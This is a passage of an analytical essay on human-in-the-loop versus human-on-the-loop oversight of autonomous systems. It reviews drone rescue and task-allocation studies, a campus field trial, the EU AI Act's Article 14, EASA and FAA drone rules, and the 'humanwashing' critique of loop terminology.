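*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a system for sending several drones to help firefighters. In a river rescue, firefighters mark the stretch of water to search, and the drones fly search patterns and analyse their own video. When a drone's software detects a person with enough confidence, the drone raises an alert and starts tracking them. A commander checks the images before a boat crew goes to the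 spot.

In the examples Agrawal and colleagues give, people on the loop do much more than supervise, although the paper says they have a "purely supervisory role". They can change a drone's decision by giving it better information. A drone that finds a victim compares how soon the rescue boat will arrive with how soon another drone could deliver a float. If it estimates six minutes for the boat and four for the float, it requests the float. If the crew reports that the boat is two minutes away, the request is no longer needed. Responders can also point out places where victims tend to get trapped, such as tree roots on the outer banks, and the drones then fly lower or slower there.

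People can give direct commands too, such as sending a drone to check a report from social media, or change a drone's permissions, which determine the decisions it may make alone. A drone with permission to track a victim starts tracking immediately, so the commander is on the loop. If the commander withdraws that permission, the drone must get approval before tracking, and the commander is in the loop. Withdrawing permission might be sensible in weather that the drone's vision software was not trained for.

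Permissions can also override safety features. A drone with a low battery normally flies home, but the US Navy suggested an exception when someone falls overboard. If no other drone or rescue unit were nearby, the drone would stay until its battery ran out, land on the water and serve as a beacon. A person could still order it home.

Agrawal and colleagues developed these scenarios through interviews, design sessions and early field tests with emergency responders. The scenarios are good evidence of what responders wanted from the role, but they don't show how well people perform it.

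In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues tested a similar role with 40 participants and simulated drones. Two people sat side by side, one allocating tasks and the other watching the video. When a drone dropped out, the planning software proposed a new allocation, and the pair checked it, changed it if necessary and put it into effect.

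They could also set part of a plan and leave the rest to the software. If the planner sent drones A, B and C to points X, Y and Z, the operator could insist that A go to Y. The software would then remove A's other options and divide the remaining points between B and C. The MIT operators couldn't assign a task to a particular vehicle.

Participants had a lower workload and replanned better with the planner's help than when they allocated every task by hand. Like the German tests with army aviators, this comparison doesn't show what people add to the planner's work.

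### A field trial of both arrangements

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, compared the two arrangements in an outdoor game on a university campus. Players with smartphones had to carry virtual targets to safety before an imaginary radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two people with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter. Only the headquarters team could see the whole cloud. A software planner paired the players and assigned their targets, so it directed people rather than drones.

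In the on-the-loop version, the planner sent its instructions straight to the players, who could accept or reject them. Headquarters watched and could intervene only by sending text messages. In the in-the-loop version, headquarters asked for a plan, edited it if necessary and approved it before the players saw it. Headquarters could also tell the planner to keep a particular assignment. Players could still object, but headquarters made the final decision.

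| Result over two sessions | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Instructions accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Instructions completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

Players therefore completed about two fifths of the instructions in the on-the-loop version and almost three quarters in the in-the-loop version, but they rescued about the same share of the targets in both. The in-the-loop teams rescued more targets in total, 28 compared with 23, but they also had more available.

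Many of the planner's instructions failed because the planner did not account for the social disruption of splitting people up. Players followed 21 of the 23 instructions that gave an existing pair a new target after it finished the last one. They followed half of those that required new pairs after a task, and only 22% of those that interrupted a task. They followed only one of the 17 instructions to join someone too far away to see.

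Headquarters could do little about this in the on-the-loop version. Players carried out only 5 of the 16 instructions that headquarters sent by text, and the headquarters staff said they felt they were supporting the planner rather than controlling it.

In the in-the-loop version, headquarters approved 34 of the planner's 45 proposed assignments unchanged. The corrections headquarters made sometimes helped. The planner once proposed reassigning two players who were already on their way to a target, because they hadn't both pressed "accept". The operator noticed and kept them on the task. But another operator called the planner's first assignments "stupid" and replaced three of the four with targets close to the cloud. Two players "died" and only one of the three new assignments succeeded.

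The higher completion rate in the in-the-loop version is weak evidence that approval works better than supervision. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the groups and changes to the screens could explain some of the difference. The later version also showed players their task on a map and gave headquarters an extra operator. The percentages include only assignments that headquarters approved. Of all 50 assignments that the planner or headquarters drew up, players completed 56%.

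A bigger problem is that in the on-the-loop version, headquarters could send a message, but only the players could reject an instruction. The trial compared a supervisor with almost no control to one with good tools for approving and editing plans, so it did not test whether consent works better than a usable veto.

### The EU guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the term in a different sense in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines list three approaches to human oversight:

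- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The group thought this often impossible or undesirable.
- **Human on the loop:** "human intervention during the design cycle of the system and monitoring the system's operation".
- **Human in command:** a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

The second definition includes work on the design, which the military usage did not, and doesn't mention stopping the system. The guidelines instead give the ability to override a decision as an example of being in command. So a person who helped design a system and now reads its logs could be on the loop under this definition. A Patriot operator who can stop a launch but had no part in the design would meet only half of it.

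The definition makes more sense for software that scores thousands of loan applications a day. Nobody could watch each decision, but a person could review the results each month and change the scoring rules. For a weapon or a rescue drone, a monthly review would come too late to prevent the first mistake.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate these kinds of intervention by what they can change. A person on the loop may watch live and stop a decision before it takes effect. They may review decisions later and change how the system behaves in future. Or they may set limits in advance, as a commander does when restricting a drone to one valley for 30 minutes. Baum and Laux count this last kind as on-the-loop control only if the person can see how the system behaves in a particular setting and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit is part of the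 design.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision. A person in the loop is a "gate", because the process can't produce a decision without them. A person on the loop is a "switch", because the process runs by default but the person can stop or redirect it. The change comes between levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation. They argue that this is a change in the kind of role the person has, though the scale makes it look like one more step.

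A person whose approval is required is in the loop even if they never refuse, as with a bored official who clicks "approve" all day. By contrast, a supervisor who watches carefully but doesn't intervene has no effect on that decision. The supervision may still be valuable if they would have stopped a bad one.

One person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's approval to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

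The answer also depends on what counts as the process. For example, the operator of the four vehicles had to approve a new schedule before it was adopted, but the mission could continue without the operator's approval.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its "high-risk" category includes software for hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions in products. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems but doesn't use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop".

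The first requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The second gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

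The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure

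The fifth covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

These duties go further than the weapons definitions, which require an override but not an operator who understands the system. The duty on automation bias is probably the hardest to meet. Training can make people aware of the bias, but the simulator studies give little reason to think awareness alone will prevent it. The requirement to stop in a safe state is useful for machines like drones, because shutting down an engine in flight can cause a crash.

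Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. They contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The wording of Article 22 suggests that a person must approve each decision, so an official who approves everything without reading it might appear to satisfy it, although a well-prepared supervisor with a veto could offer more protection.

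Their reading fits most of Article 14, except the rule on remote identification, which puts two people in the loop because the user can't act on a match until they confirm it. Baum and Laux accept that an overseer may also have an in-the-loop role, but warn that people who help run a process can lose the distance needed to judge it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the software to show when its user disagrees with an independent benchmark.

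The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), sets a higher standard in its guidance on automated decisions. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The nine MIT collaborators would do well on the test for effective oversight when searching, but not when tracking.

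That test is harder to apply to someone who supervises a reliable machine. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the supervisor may have had no observable effect, even if they would have caught a serious error. An organisation could check whether they would by introducing simulated faults and recording how many the supervisor stops in time.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Leaseurope (2026), the trade body for European leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

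Companies also need technical standards to turn the duties into designs they can test. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), noted in December that a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could buy the four-vehicle system for combat without complying with Article 14. If a rescue service used the same software, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but Article 14 would apply only if the software met the definition of high-risk.

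### Aviation

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to most civil drones either. Under the 2024 text, EU aviation law governs drone safety, and the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also changes the main aviation safety regulation.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined levels of AI in a 2024 concept paper. At level 1, the software assists a person. At level 2, the person and the software work as a team, with a division of tasks that is either fixed or can be adjusted as they go. At level 3A, the system decides and acts but a person can override it, which is not possible at level 3B.

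Level 3A is closest to on-the-loop supervision as weapons policy defines it. But the paper's detailed guidance covered only levels 1 and 2, so it was more useful for designing systems that work alongside a person than systems that a person only supervises.

Under Part 107, the American rules for small drones, a pilot without a waiver must be able to see the aircraft and may fly only one at a time. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. A "flight coordinator" would monitor highly automated drones and intervene when necessary, and an "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the operation as a whole. The final rules may differ.

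The flight coordinator's job is much like the one planned in 2002 for the UCAV operator, who was to have no joystick. Both have the same weakness, because a person who can intervene only through on-screen commands depends on the designer having included the right one, as the Helios accident showed.

### The definitions side by side

The table compares the four-vehicle operator with the people described in the main definitions. It omits the FAA's proposal because the proposal sets out jobs and doesn't define a type of control.

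| Definition or role | Who starts an action? | Is consent needed? | Can the person change goals? | Can the person stop it, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-vehicle operator | The vehicles follow the approved plan, and the software proposes new ones | Yes, for new schedules and weapon launches | Partly, by adding search tasks and setting priorities | Can refuse a schedule or launch beforehand, but the vehicles continue with the old plan |
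| On-the-loop weapon (Human Rights Watch, 2012) | The weapon | No | Not covered | Yes, during operation, with no minimum time |
| Supervised weapon (Directive 3000.09) | The weapon, after activation | No | Not covered | Yes, after activation, with no minimum time |
| Emergency drones (Agrawal and colleagues) | The drone, within its permissions | Only for actions outside its permissions | Yes | Yes, by command during the mission |
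| On-the-loop headquarters (Fischer and colleagues) | The planner | Not from headquarters, but players can refuse | No | Can only ask by text during the game |
| EU guidelines (2019) | The system | Not for every decision | Yes, during design | Not part of the on-the-loop definition |
| On-the-loop person (Baum and Laux) | The system | No | Yes, by setting limits in advance | Yes, before a decision takes effect if watching live |
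| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on the system | Usually not, except for remote identification | Not required | Yes, while the system is in use |
| EASA level 3A (2024) | The system | No | Not specified | Yes, by overriding it |

The four-vehicle operator is in the loop under both weapons definitions. Agrawal and colleagues would probably call the same person on the loop, because in their system too, drones request confirmation in some cases and commanders add information and goals during the mission.

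The closest match in the outdoor game is the in-the-loop headquarters, which could edit each plan and had to approve it. The EU guidelines lead to a similar classification, since the operator can intervene whenever the software proposes a new schedule. The MIT participants had no part in the planner's design. Those in the later experiment who could change its objective function came a little closer to the guidelines' on-the-loop role, though they chose among settings that the designers had provided.

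Under Baum and Laux's test, the operator is a gate for schedules and launches, and a switch when adding a search task to a mission that would continue without it. The system would probably be level 2 in EASA's scheme, because the software needs approval before it changes the plan.

Article 14 requires more than including a person in the process. The operator of the four vehicles could reject a new schedule from the software, but doing so doesn't stop the vehicles, so the power to approve schedules wouldn't by itself meet the duty to provide a safe stop. The operator would also need to understand the planner well, which participants in the later experiment generally did not.

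### The "humanwashing" critique

Wilson and colleagues think writers should be much more careful with the word "loop". They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it can make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. Their technical objection is that software which makes decisions about people has no control loop.

The term "control loop" describes a drone's navigation and search better than its weapon launches. The drone can observe the damage after a strike, and the crew can use that information to choose the next target, but they cannot undo the strike. Approving a launch is more like a doctor authorising an irreversible operation than an autopilot correcting its altitude. Using "on the loop" for both the flight and the strike obscures the difference between actions that can be corrected and those that cannot.

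Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists when people's feedback helps software learn. Emergency drones could have such a loop if a commander's corrections were used to retrain their vision software, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. But the retraining would improve only later searches, so someone would still have to catch false sightings during the current one.

Wilson and colleagues also challenge the assumption that adding a person improves decisions. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks but better in creative ones. It also tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

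This average isn't conclusive for drones, whose operators do several kinds of work, but the pattern resembles the MIT results, in which people helped where the planner was weak. The pattern suggests that designers should ask for human judgment on particular tasks instead of requiring approval for everything.

Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions made "solely" by machines, so an organisation may benefit from mentioning a human role without explaining it. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.
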